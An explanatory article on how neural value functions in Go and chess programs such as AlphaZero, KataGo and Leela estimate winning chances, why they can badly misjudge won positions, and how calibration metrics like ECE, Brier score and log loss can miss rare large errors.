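# Large misjudgements by learned value functions in board games and how to measure their calibration

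## How game programs learn to estimate winning chances

The strongest Go and chess programs contain a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a given board position. Researchers call the part that produces this estimate the value function, or sometimes the value network or value head. Its output V runs from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win) for a given player. With such networks, the Go program KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero play well above human level. Yet these networks sometimes estimate a chance below one in ten for a won position, meaning one that the player can win against any defence. These errors are hard to study because the true result of nearly all Go and chess positions is unknown.

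### From handwritten evaluation to learned values

Since the early years of computer chess, game programs have combined an evaluation function, which scores a position, with a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and also identifies it in Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In chess, programmers wrote the evaluation largely by hand, as a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

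Handwritten evaluation failed in Go for decades because the worth of a stone depends on so much of the board around it. The game has roughly 10^170 legal positions and about 250 possible moves at a typical turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). DeepMind's AlphaGo overcame this difficulty by combining search with learned networks. It learned first from 30 million positions from human expert games and then from games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. A year later, AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

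Several open-source programs follow the AlphaZero plan. Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached superhuman level in Go after two weeks of training on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Leela Zero runs on computing time that volunteers donate, and Leela Chess Zero is its counterpart for chess. David Wu, who created KataGo, reported in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020) that it overtook ELF's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had received more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The current release, version 1.18, dates from August 2026. KataGo's website lists 958 networks from a volunteer training run that began in November 2020. The newest are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Earlier ones were convolutional,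 meaning their layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points of the board.

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, descends from the older line of programs. It searches far more positions per second than AlphaZero did, and it now also has a small, fast neural evaluator. According to the Stockfish 19 announcement, its developers train that evaluator on hundreds of billions of positions, after rescoring all of them with a strong Leela Chess Zero network. Stockfish is therefore not a wholly independent check on Leela.

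Developers compare such programs by Elo rating. A program that leads its opponent by D points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76%. Stockfish 19 gains at most 44 points over its predecessor, which corresponds to about 56%.

### A few terms from Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures the group and removes its stones from the board. At the end, each player scores a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The second player also receives compensation, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points. The half point rules out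 draws.

Much of Go depends on life and death, the players' term for whether the opponent can capture a given group of stones. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, since the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that cannot escape capture is dead even while its stones are still on the board, which can make an evaluation badly wrong. If a group of 40 stones dies, its points pass from one side to the other and the margin shifts by 80, enough to reverse the result of almost any game.

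A ladder is a chase in which the defender keeps extending a group that is down to one liberty and the attacker keeps cutting it back to one. The chase runs diagonally across the board, and a single stone near the far corner can decide the outcome. People read ladders easily because every step is forced. To help with ladders, the input to KataGo's network includes a marker for stones that a ladder would catch.

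### The training loop

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, the value and the policy. The policy gives each legal move a prior probability of being the one to choose, before any look-ahead. Researchers call these outputs the raw network when they are used without search.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning*, start AlphaZero's training loop from a network with random weights. The program plays games against itself (self-play). Before every move, it runs a search of 800 simulated lines of play, guided by the network's values and policy. It then picks a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried each option. It also adds noise to the policy at the start of the search so that unpromising moves are sometimes tried.

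Each finished game has a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Positions from the game go into the training data with two labels each. The value label is z from the perspective of the player to move. The policy label is the distribution of the search's visits over the moves, which is normally a better guide to good moves than the prior the search started from. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to bring both outputs closer to their labels, and the adjusted network plays the next games.

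AlphaZero updates a single network continually. AlphaGo Zero replaced its network only when a new one beat it by a margin of 55%, and in KataGo's 19-day run a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games. Each successive network is called a generation. During training, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess and 21 million games of Go against itself. In a 100-game chess match against the Stockfish of the time, it won 28 games and drew the other 72.

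This loop has no source for the true result of a position under perfect play. The label z is only the result of a game between two copies of a fallible player. If White has a forced win at move 100 and spoils it at move 180, the position at move 100 enters the data as a loss for White. Wu also points out that a game yields only one noisy binary result for the value, however many moves it lasts. KataGo therefore runs a full search on only a quarter of turns and a much shorter one on the others, so that it can play more games in the same computing time. It also trains the network to predict the final score and the final owner of every point. If the network loses a game by misjudging one corner, the ownership labels indicate which corner it was, while the result alone does not.

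### What the value output converges to

AlphaZero's training minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln P(a) + k‖θ‖²

where v is the value on a scale from −1 to 1, P(a) the prior for move a, π(a) the share of search visits that went to a, and θ the network's weights; the last term keeps the weights small. Only the first term concerns the value. KataGo replaces it with a cross-entropy, −[y ln V + (1 − y) ln(1 − V)], where y is 1 if the player to move went on to win and 0 otherwise.

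Now suppose that n training positions look alike to the network, so that it gives them all the same value. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero shows which value is best:

Squared error: −2 Σ(zᵢ − v) = 0, so v = (1/n) Σ zᵢ.

Cross-entropy, with w wins: −w/V + (n − w)/(1 − V) = 0, so V = w/n.

Either way, the best output is the average result. Training pushes real networks toward this average, but they only approximate it because they use the same weights for all positions. If 1,000 positions look alike to the network and the player to move went on to win from 20 of them, the best output is 0.02 for every one, including any forced wins. Whether 0.02 is a mistake for a forced win depends on which probability the output is supposed to estimate.

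Squared error and cross-entropy have the same minimum but differ in how heavily they penalise extreme errors. For a game that the player won, AlphaZero's squared error rises only from 3.24 at V = 0.1 to 3.99 at V = 0.001. Cross-entropy loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9 between the same two outputs, and it grows without limit as V approaches zero.

A value v on the scale −1 to 1 can be converted to the scale 0 to 1 with p = (v + 1)/2. In Go with a fractional komi, p is the estimated chance of winning. In games with draws, it is an expected score. If W, D and L are the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, then v = W − L and, because the three add up to 1, p = W + D/2. In chess, p = 0.5 can therefore describe either a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero estimates the expected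 outcome. Under perfect play, a won chess position has p = 1 whether p is a winning chance or an expected score, so an estimate of p near 0 for the winning side is as wrong in chess as in Go. Such an estimate can also end the game, since AlphaZero resigned its match games when its estimate fell to 5%.

### How search uses the values

These programs seldom play straight from the raw network. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each simulation starts at the current position and goes down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest

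Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n).

Here Q is the average of the values found so far in the part of the tree below that move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. P is the move's prior from the policy, n is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration against results. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and has the network evaluate it, or takes the value from the rules if the game is over. The program then includes this value in the average for each move that led to the position, switching the sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits. KataGo also includes a smaller term for the margin of victory, so its Q does not depend only on winning and losing.

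The averaging differs from minimax, the method used in older chess engines, which backs up the value of the single best line for both sides. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits neural networks because errors in individual evaluations tend to cancel over a large tree, whereas minimax can carry the largest error up to the root. Errors cancel only if some are too high and others too low. If a network evaluates a dead group as alive, it will probably do so in most of the positions that follow a move, and the average will be wrong too.

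Suppose c is 1.1, KataGo's setting, and consider two possible moves. Move A has a prior of 0.6 and an average value of 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1. Move B has a prior of 0.05 and, after a single visit, an average of 0.1. At 100 visits, 99 of them to A, the rule gives A 0.466 and B 0.375, so the search stays with A. By 169 visits, if A's average holds, B leads by 0.458 to 0.451 and gets a second visit. If B's first evaluation had been −0.8 instead (V = 0.1), its second visit would have come only after about 1,950 visits. AlphaZero's training searches stopped at 800, and stopping before a move is revisited is one way a search can fail to correct a bad value.

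## What a win probability can be wrong about

Calling a value wrong requires a right value to compare it with, and a Go position has three serious candidates. The true result is 1 if the player can force a win and 0 if the opponent can. The self-play share is the fraction of games the player would win if the program played on from the position against itself. The searched value is the same network's estimate after a search with a stated number of visits. All three lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to confuse, but for a single position they can differ by almost 1.

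### An argument over margins of error

In Go, a program's "winrate" is its estimate of a player's chance of winning, usually taken after some search and written as a percentage. In August 2018 Bill Spight complained in the forum thread *On the accuracy of winrates* that winrates are not the win rates of anything known. He wrote that a winrate of 60% for White does not mean White would win about 6,000 of 10,000 games from that position, and he wanted winrates to come with margins of error.

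A year later KataGo's author David Wu, who posts as lightvector, asked him in the thread *This 'n' that* (2019) what the error was meant to be measured against. Against perfect play, Wu wrote, an estimate of 60% is off by either 40 or 60 points, and usually nobody can tell which. Against the program's own training games, the right answer might also be 0% or 100%, because many programs randomise only their early moves and then always play the move their search ranks highest. Against games between human professionals, the errors would be far larger than 4 points, because professionals so often lose positions that a program rates as nearly won. One could also compare a winrate with the one the program gives some moves later, but over a single move the difference is mostly fluctuation, and by the end of the game the later winrate is 0% or 100%.

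Spight granted that a researcher has to specify the standard, but he was concerned about people who review their games with a program and treat a loss of 2%, or even half a percent, as a mistake. He thought anyone who comes up with an approximate measure should want to know its errors. He proposed a margin of 4 points, which he called an educated guess, for ELF's winrates near 50% with at least 4,000 playouts (a count of search effort close to visits).

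Wu answered that a winrate predicts an event with two outcomes, so the percentage already expresses the uncertainty. He compared it to a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. It will either rain or not, and there is no actual 70% in the world against which to measure a further error. If a program's forecasts of 80% come true 80% of the time, four out of five are 20 points too low and the fifth is 80 points too high. Any other error depends entirely on what one compares the forecast with.

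Spight returned to the argument that November in *Find the best move (AI will be no help)* (2019). He wrote that perfect play may be fixed, but our knowledge of it is uncertain, and probabilities depend on knowledge. The chance that the ninth card of a shuffled deck is the jack of diamonds is 1/52. If someone turns the card over and it is the jack, that does not mean the estimate of 1/52 was off by 51/52. He suggested collecting many positions with the same winrate and counting the wins, which is a test of calibration.

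The card example works because nobody can see the card. In Go, everything that determines the true result is on the board, so a stronger player or a longer search may find what the network missed. An output of 0.02 can therefore be the best one for a set of similar-looking positions and still be badly wrong for a forced win among them. Wu's weather analogy also allows for this, since a better model might forecast 10% where the first forecast 70% because it picks up features the first one misses. Wu is right that a single winrate has no error in itself, but as Spight argues, the error can be measured once someone sets a standard.

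### One position and three standards

Suppose Black has a won position, but the only winning line requires four exact moves in a row and every alternative loses. If the program finds each move with probability 0.56 in self-play, it finds all four and wins in 0.56⁴ of games, or about 10%. A network that outputs V = 0.1 therefore predicts the self-play win rate correctly, but its output is 0.9 below the position's true value of 1.

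The value a search returns depends on its number of visits. If the network estimates a win probability of 0.10, a search of 800 visits might stop before the end of the winning line and return 0.12, while one of 100,000 visits might find the win and return 0.95. The network's measured error would be 0.02 against the shorter search and 0.85 against the longer one.

Only the true result stays the same when the program changes. If a later version finds each of the four moves with a probability of 0.9, its self-play share is 0.66, and the old value of 0.1 no longer matches it. The self-play share also depends on the program's settings. If the program always plays the move with the most visits and that move is wrong, it loses every game from the position, and the share is 0. Results in full-strength matches can also differ from those in the noisier training games. Any report of a self-play share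 therefore has to include the number of visits and the amount of randomness.

Even with the settings fixed, a network's output may differ from the share. The output only approximates its training target, and dfan, another contributor to Spight's thread, points out that this target changes as the program improves.

Forum users checked some extreme values by having programs play on from the positions, and Uberdude reported the results in the same thread. ELF's network gave one side a 4% chance of winning, but that side won 11 of 50 games (22%) at 1,600 visits per move. If its true chance were 4%, it would win 11 or more games in fewer than one in 100,000 such matches. In another position, ELF gave Black 1% and Leela Zero gave Black 25%, and Black won 22% of 170 games. The tests are weaker evidence because the users ran ELF's network inside Leela Zero's search program instead of its own, and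 because they had picked the positions for their extreme values. Spight noted that positions picked this way should produce less extreme results, though he still found the size of the gap shocking.

moha, a further participant, objected that a match was the wrong test. Random slips pull match results toward 50%, so if one reads ELF's 4% as a best guess at the winner under perfect play, it may be more accurate than 22%. Take the position with 4%. If that side is really lost, the value misses the true result by only 0.04, and if it is really won, by 0.96. In both cases it misses the observed self-play share by 0.18. The match cannot decide between the two cases, and moha admitted that no program had trained on perfect play.

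The searched value is the easiest of the three to obtain, since it needs only the program and some computing time. Uberdude points out that repeating the same search changes the winrate by a point or two at most, because of small variations from running on several processor threads. A search vastly longer than 20,000 playouts can change it much more, because a program may need a great many playouts to read a ladder or find a refutation.

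It is not obvious how long a search must run to give a reliable value. In Spight's thread, Jan van Rongen used one Leela Zero network to review a professional game at several playout counts. On average, it rated Black's moves 3.24 points below its own choices at 1,600 playouts, 0.40 points below at 51,200 and 0.38 below at a million. In a game between strong amateurs, the average gap was 2.46 points at 1,600 playouts, 1.65 at 51,200 and 1.48 at 409,600. The averages had mostly settled by about 50,000 playouts. But the average over a game can settle while a single position in it remains misjudged, and a search that never tries the winning move will settle on a wrong value.

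A search can also find a move's refutation before the win probability fully reflects it. moha gives the example of a move at 70% whose refutation turns up after a few thousand visits. If the move has 2,000 visits averaging 0.70 and each further visit returns the correct value of 0.30, the average is still 0.57 after 1,000 more visits and 0.50 after 2,000 more. Stopping the search at either point gives a mix of the old and new evaluations.

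### What counts as a large misjudgement

A large misjudgement is a won position that the value function rates below 0.1 for the winning player. Thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 pick out more extreme cases. A position counts as won if the player wins under perfect play, even if the program could not win it in self-play. In the example with four exact moves, V = 0.1, which is exactly at the threshold. If the program won only 8% of its self-play games from that position, a value function that predicted self-play perfectly would give 0.08, which would count as a large misjudgement.

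The definition applies even though the network never trained on true results, because it records only whether the number is wrong for the position, not why. A user who asks whether a group is dead wants to know its true status, and a program that resigns a won position at 5% loses the game whatever the reason for the 5%. The self-play share still helps explain the error. If the share is also low, the program cannot win the position in practice either, and the network has reproduced a weakness of the whole program. If the share is high, the network has also missed its own training target.

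Underrating a won position for one player is the same error as overrating it for the opponent, because one player's value is 1 minus the other's. If Black is winning and the network gives Black 0.03, it gives White 0.97. A count of large misjudgements must include such a position only once. After Black makes the winning move, it is White's turn and the network estimates White's chance of winning. If that estimate is 0.96, the network is making the same error as it did a move earlier.

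In games with draws, the definition covers only positions that one player can win under perfect play. It therefore excludes a drawn chess position that the network evaluates at 0.95, even though that evaluation is badly wrong. Each count also has to come with the number of search visits, because a large misjudgement by the raw network may disappear after 50 visits or persist after 50,000.

A misjudged value does not always lead to a bad move. Wu points out that the errors for two moves can be closely correlated if both lead to almost the same positions, and then they cancel when the program compares the moves. If a network rates every continuation 0.8 too low, it still ranks them correctly. The error does harm when it affects only some continuations, or when the program uses the value itself, for instance to decide whether to resign.

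### Measuring the size of an error

For a won position, the plain difference between the result and the predicted win probability V is 1 − V. This measure is simple and suits the search, which averages values on the same linear scale, so valuing the position at 0.01 distorts an average almost as much as valuing it at 0.0001. But it barely distinguishes large misjudgements from one another, because they all score between 0.9 and 1.

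Log loss, −ln V, does separate V = 0.01 from V = 0.0001. It is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second, and each further tenfold drop in V adds 2.3. However, a few positions can dominate an average. A single won position at V = 0.0001 contributes as much as 87 won positions at V = 0.9. Log loss also depends on how extreme a network's outputs are in general, which Wu observes varies greatly between networks, with stronger ones typically giving more extreme values for the same advantage. A network may therefore have a higher log loss than another on a won position although both have misjudged the board by the same amount.

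Counting in points avoids part of this difficulty. The idea is to give the winning player extra points, by shifting komi, until V crosses 0.5. The size of the shift is how far behind the network takes that player to be. SAI, a program for Go on a 9 by 9 board, has the shift built in. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, replaced the single value output with two numbers, α and β, which define a whole curve of winning chances:

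V(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + k + x))).

α is the expected point difference on the board for the player to move. The komi k is positive if that player is White and negative if Black, and x is the number of bonus points. V(0) is the usual value. The curve crosses 0.5 at x = −(α + k), where the bonus offsets the predicted deficit. The parameter β sets how steep the curve is at that point, and a steep curve means high confidence in the predicted score.

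A finished game shows only who won at one komi, which is little evidence for a whole curve. Morandin and colleagues therefore gave each position in SAI's games a 2% chance of branching into a new game, with komi reset so that the network rated the two sides as equal. In earlier work on a 7 by 7 board, they needed this branching to get accurate scores. With it, the predicted margin in finished or nearly finished positions was typically within half a point of the real one, with β above 5. For the empty 7 by 7 board, α was about 9, consistent with the komi of 9 suggested by strong professionals' tentative solutions.

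Solving the formula for the shift that brings an ordinary value V up to 0.5 gives

x = (1/β) ln((1 − V)/V).

| V for the winning player | Plain difference | Log loss | Shift at β = 0.1 | Shift at β = 1 | Shift at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 22 points | 2.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.6 | 46 points | 4.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 69 points | 6.9 points | 1.4 points |
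| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 92 points | 9.2 points | 1.8 points |

At a fixed β, the shift grows almost linearly with log loss, so the information it adds is in the differences between columns. A value of 0.01 may come from miscounting a close endgame by about a point or from mistaking a large living group for a dead one. The plain difference and log loss are the same in both cases.

The shift understates the full error in points because it measures only the distance from the network's predicted score to an even game. In the earlier example, suppose Black wins by 10 points with the four exact moves and loses by 20 without them, and the network predicts the 20-point loss. A shift of 20 points brings V to 0.5, but the prediction is wrong by 30 points, which can be calculated only if the true score is known.

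Shifting komi can also mislead because it changes the game. With 20 extra points, Black no longer needs the difficult line to win, so the network is evaluating an easier problem than the one it misjudged. A smooth curve also doesn't fit every position. dfan distinguishes a 50% early in the game, when many outcomes are still possible, from a 50% that depends on a single capturing race the program cannot read. If Black wins or loses by 30 points depending on such a race, Black's winning chance is the same for every shift smaller than 30 points, and SAI's formula cannot represent that flat stretch. Chess has no komi, so only the plain difference and log loss can be used there.

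Programs can also use the shift to play better. When the win probability is close to 0 or 1, good and bad moves have nearly the same value, and Morandin and colleagues report that this leads programs like AlphaGo to play inexact moves. SAI can average its curve over a range of bonus points where the moves still differ in value. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* describes a simpler remedy for a losing program that has begun to make threats the opponent can easily answer. The program adjusts komi internally until it has a good chance of winning, so that it plays sensibly while waiting for the opponent to make a mistake.

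### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

The fourth game of the 2016 match shows how much these choices matter. Lee had lost the first three games. He was playing White and was behind when he played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two enemy stones) at L11. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

During the game, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79 but had only realised it around move 87. According to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he then explained that he meant the value network's output, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87."

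The commentator Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, called move 78 brilliant and said that it enabled Lee to win (American Go E-Journal, *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4*, 2016). It did work against the replies AlphaGo chose, but most of the analysis suggests that it fails against the best defence. On the day of the game, Uberdude noted in apetresc's thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) that the commentators Kim Myungwan and Haylee could not make move 78, a wedge, work if Black answered correctly. In *Revisiting Lee Sedol's match 4 "God move" with Leela Zero* (2018), luigi reports that Kim, also 9 dan, thought Black should have replied at L10 rather than at K10, where AlphaGo played.

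Other programs have given mixed evidence. In luigi's thread, Uberdude quotes someone who let Leela Zero play both sides after move 78 and found that its first replies for Black matched AlphaGo's. Uberdude adds that the wedge was not actually good. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by AI Sensei, a company that offers analysis with KataGo, shows KataGo keeping a comfortable lead for Black in the continuation. That lead also comes from a learned value function, so it supports Kim's reading without proving it. On balance, this evidence suggests that Black was still winning after move 78 and lost the advantage with move 79, but nobody has solved the position.

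If the 70% belongs to the position before AlphaGo's reply, it correctly favoured AlphaGo and was only 0.3 below the true result. If it belongs to the position after K10, Lee was winning but the network gave him only a 0.3 chance, so the plain difference is 0.7 and the log loss is 1.2. That error was serious and lost AlphaGo the game, but it doesn't count as a large misjudgement because 0.3 is three times the limit. Hassabis's tweet gives no figures for the moves in between, and AlphaGo had no published komi curve for calculating the error in points.

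The same 70% for Black might have been an accurate forecast of self-play, if AlphaGo, playing White after K10, would itself have failed to find the win in seven games out of ten. The later fall at move 87 does not test this, because by then Lee had played the moves that AlphaGo might have missed. The network's output was also only part of AlphaGo's evaluation. Programs of that generation, as moha recalls, averaged it with the results of quick simulated games, so the estimate that guided AlphaGo's search at move 79 may have differed from 70%.

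The search had also examined little of what would follow the wedge. In an interview that Uberdude relays, Hassabis said AlphaGo had put the chance of White playing at L11 below 1 in 10,000. Uberdude takes this to be the policy network's probability. In the selection rule AlphaZero later used, with c set to 1.1, a prior of 0.0001 adds only 0.11 to the score of an untried move after a million visits to the position. AlphaGo could therefore have searched for a long time before Lee's move without examining what followed it.

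## Calibration and how rare large errors escape it

One game is not enough to judge whether AlphaGo's 70% estimate at move 79 was a good forecast, but a thousand positions with the same estimate could be. If the player wins about 700 of them, the network is calibrated at that value. Spight's proposed test pools many positions in this way, so a few very bad estimates barely change its result.

### What calibration requires

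Let y be 1 if the player in question goes on to win from a position and 0 otherwise. A value function is perfectly calibrated if

P(y = 1 | V = v) = v for every v between 0 and 1.

The formula means that the player wins a fraction v of all positions assigned the value v. It does not specify which positions are tested or who plays them to the end.

Machine-learning papers often use a slightly different definition, which also appears in the appendix to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026). This definition uses confidence, the probability the network assigns to its preferred answer, so V = 0.01 becomes a prediction of a loss with confidence 0.99. In a game without draws, the two definitions agree if the test includes every position from both players' sides.

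Calibration alone does not make a value function useful. If the player to move wins half the positions in a test, a network A that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. It has no sharpness, because its values never move away from the base rate, which is the overall share of wins. Accuracy is the share of positions in which the player with the higher value wins. Two other networks, B and C, agree on which player is ahead in every position, and both are accurate 80% of the time. B always gives the player it favours a value of 0.8, while C always gives 0.99. C is sharper, but only B is calibrated.

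### Diagrams and scores

A reliability diagram groups positions into bins by V and plots each bin's share of wins against its average V. For a calibrated network the points lie on the diagonal, and a point above it means the player wins more often than the network estimates. A histogram of the number of positions per bin usually accompanies the diagram, because one point may represent half a million positions and another only five.

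The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. If bin k contains n_k of the N positions, with average value V_k and share of wins w_k, then

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |w_k − V_k|.

Wide bins can hide large errors in values near 0 and 1. With ten equal bins, every value below 0.1 falls into the first one. Suppose that bin contains 50,000 positions with V = 0.001, of which the player wins 1%, and 50,000 with V = 0.05, of which the player wins 4.1%. The average value and the share of wins are both 2.55%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although half of its values are too low by a factor of ten. Bins that shrink by powers of ten toward 0 and 1 would separate the two groups and reveal the error.

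The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between value and result:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − Vᵢ)².

In a game without draws, this is a quarter of the squared error that AlphaZero's training minimises, because AlphaZero's scale is twice as wide. If all positions in a bin have the same value, and w is the overall share of wins, the score splits into three terms:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(V_k − w_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(w_k − w)² + w(1 − w).

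The first term, reliability, measures miscalibration, so lower is better. The second, resolution, is high when the network separates positions with different win rates. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the test set. Network B's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Network C has the same resolution but a reliability term of 0.19², or 0.036, so its score is 0.196.

Log loss over a test set is the average of the cross-entropy that KataGo minimises:

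Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln Vᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − Vᵢ)].

| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.5 | no favourite | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| B: favourite at 0.8 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| C: favourite at 0.99 | 80% | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.93 |

By the Brier score C is better than A, while by log loss it is worse because of its confident mistakes.

In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained a network on 30 million self-play games, with a separate output for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5, and tested it on 10,000 games from the Go server KGS with a komi of only 0.5, which favours Black. At the start of the game the network gave Black a 63% chance of winning, but Black won 39.88% of these games, because the stronger player usually takes White when komi is this low. The 63% was therefore badly calibrated for the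 test games, though it may have been a fair estimate for two equal players. In the decomposition of the Brier score, resolution is zero because every game gets the same starting value. The reliability term is (0.63 − 0.3988)² = 0.053 and uncertainty is 0.240, which gives a Brier score of 0.293. The paper's error measure is twice the Brier score, and its reported value of about 0.6 at the start of the game fits this calculation.

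### A thousand hidden positions

Suppose a test set contains 1,000,000 positions. The network gives the player to move V = 0.01 in 100,000 of them, and that player wins 1,000 of these, or 1%. The network also gives V = 0.01 in another 1,000 positions that contain a rare pattern, but the player to move wins 900 of those. It gives no other position in the set a value near 0.01.

The share of wins in this bin is

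(1,000 + 900)/101,000 = 1.88%.

The ordinary positions are perfectly calibrated, so the whole gap comes from the rare type. Its effect on the three scores is:

ECE: 0.101 × (0.0188 − 0.01) = 0.00089.

Brier score: 0.001 × (0.90 − 0.01)² = 0.00079.

Log loss: 0.001 × [0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99)] = 0.0038.

The last two figures are the extra loss compared with a network that gives the rare type its correct value of 0.9. Log loss rises the most, by 0.0038, which is still under 1% of network B's total.

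Differences between real networks can be larger. The errors that Wu and colleagues report on KGS games with the normal komi of 7.5 convert to Brier scores of 0.177 for an ordinary value network and 0.173 for one with an output for each komi. That difference is about five times the effect of the rare type. They also trained a network that predicts who will own each point of the board. Its Brier score was only 0.0001 better than the ordinary network's, but the program using it won more than 60% of 500 games against the program using the ordinary network. A change in the fourth decimal place can therefore accompany a clear difference in play, and one cannot tell from the score alone which positions improved.

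Only 0.0000078 of the extra Brier score, about 1%, appears in the reliability term of the decomposition. The other 99% is lost resolution, because the network has failed to separate two kinds of position with very different win rates. This loss is hard to detect because a developer can calculate a network's resolution but can't tell how high it could have been.

A careful tester would still notice that the bin in this example is miscalibrated. If the positions are independent, calibration implies about 1,010 wins in the bin, with a standard deviation of 32, but there are 1,900. The excess is hard to see on a diagram with axes from 0 to 1, because the point is less than one percentage point above the diagonal. A logarithmic axis would show that the win rate is nearly double the estimate. With 10 rare positions instead of 1,000, the excess would be 9 wins, well within chance variation.

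Even a bin with no gap can contain the same error. Suppose the player wins only 110 of the 100,000 ordinary positions and still wins 900 of the 1,000 rare ones. The total is 1,010 wins from 101,000 positions, exactly 1%, so the bin is perfectly calibrated. If the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of position, training pushes its estimate toward 1%.

### Testing one group at a time

A calibration score is an average over a test set, whatever the game or the type of value function. A class of positions that makes up a fraction f of the set can raise the ECE by at most f, because the gap between value and win rate never exceeds 1. If a tester accepts an ECE of 0.01, a class that makes up 0.001 of the set can be entirely wrong and add at most 0.001 to the score, so a passing score gives no assurance about that class.

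The class matters mainly because its share of positions can change from one use of the network to another. If an opponent can steer half of the evaluated positions into the rare type, the average gap rises from 0.00089 to about 0.45, with no change in the network. In Go, large cyclic groups are rare in normal play, but an opponent can set out to build one.

An obvious reply is to test calibration separately for each group g of positions:

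P(y = 1 | V = v, g) = v.

This works well once someone has identified the group. If a tester picks out just 20 positions with the rare pattern, the network's values imply 0.2 wins in total, but the player will win about 18. When Stockfish's developers first added win probabilities to the program, they made the conversion from score to probability depend on how far the game had progressed (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533*, 2020). They could do this because chess players already knew that a score of +1 is more likely to lead to a win in the early middlegame than late in the endgame. A single curve for both would have fitted poorly.

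Positions can also be grouped by whether the network solves them as puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a chess network on positions with a known winning move. In puzzles it calls "forgotten", where the policy misses the win, the value head gives the player to move an average win probability of 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. For the forgotten group, a draw is the most likely predicted outcome and a loss is more likely than a win, so the average V, with draws counted as half, is between 0.41 and 0.50. This average is far below the true value of 1, but not far enough to count as a large misjudgement.

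The paper also breaks down the 21.6% by move. The winning move accounts for 56% of it, and drawing or nearly drawing moves account for most of the rest. The value therefore resembles an average over the moves the network might choose, which is closer to a forecast of self-play than to an estimate of the true result.

It is harder to find groups that nobody has thought of. One can test many groups at once, an approach known in computer science as multicalibration, or train a second model to predict the difference y − V from the board. If the second model succeeds on new positions, it has found a pattern that the value function gets wrong, without anyone having to specify it in advance. But this works only if the data contain enough examples and the results expose the error. In the example, the player won 90% of the rare positions. If the program had won only 1% of them in self-play, no calibration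 score, grouped or not, would have shown the error.

### How much data the tails need

Claims about very low values require large samples. Suppose a tester collects n independent positions with very low values and the player wins none of them. If the real win rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 0.05 gives the largest win rate that the data do not rule out at the usual 95% level:

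n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Bounding the win rate at 1 in 100 therefore takes 299 positions without a win. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the sample contains one win, the bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 positions. Measuring a win rate of 1 in 1,000 takes more positions than bounding it. A standard error of a tenth of the rate requires about 100 wins, and so about 100,000 positions.

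Positions from the same game are not independent, since they all share one result. If 3,000 positions come from 60 games, the sample contains only 60 results. If none of those is a win, the upper bound on the win rate is about 5%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent positions would give.

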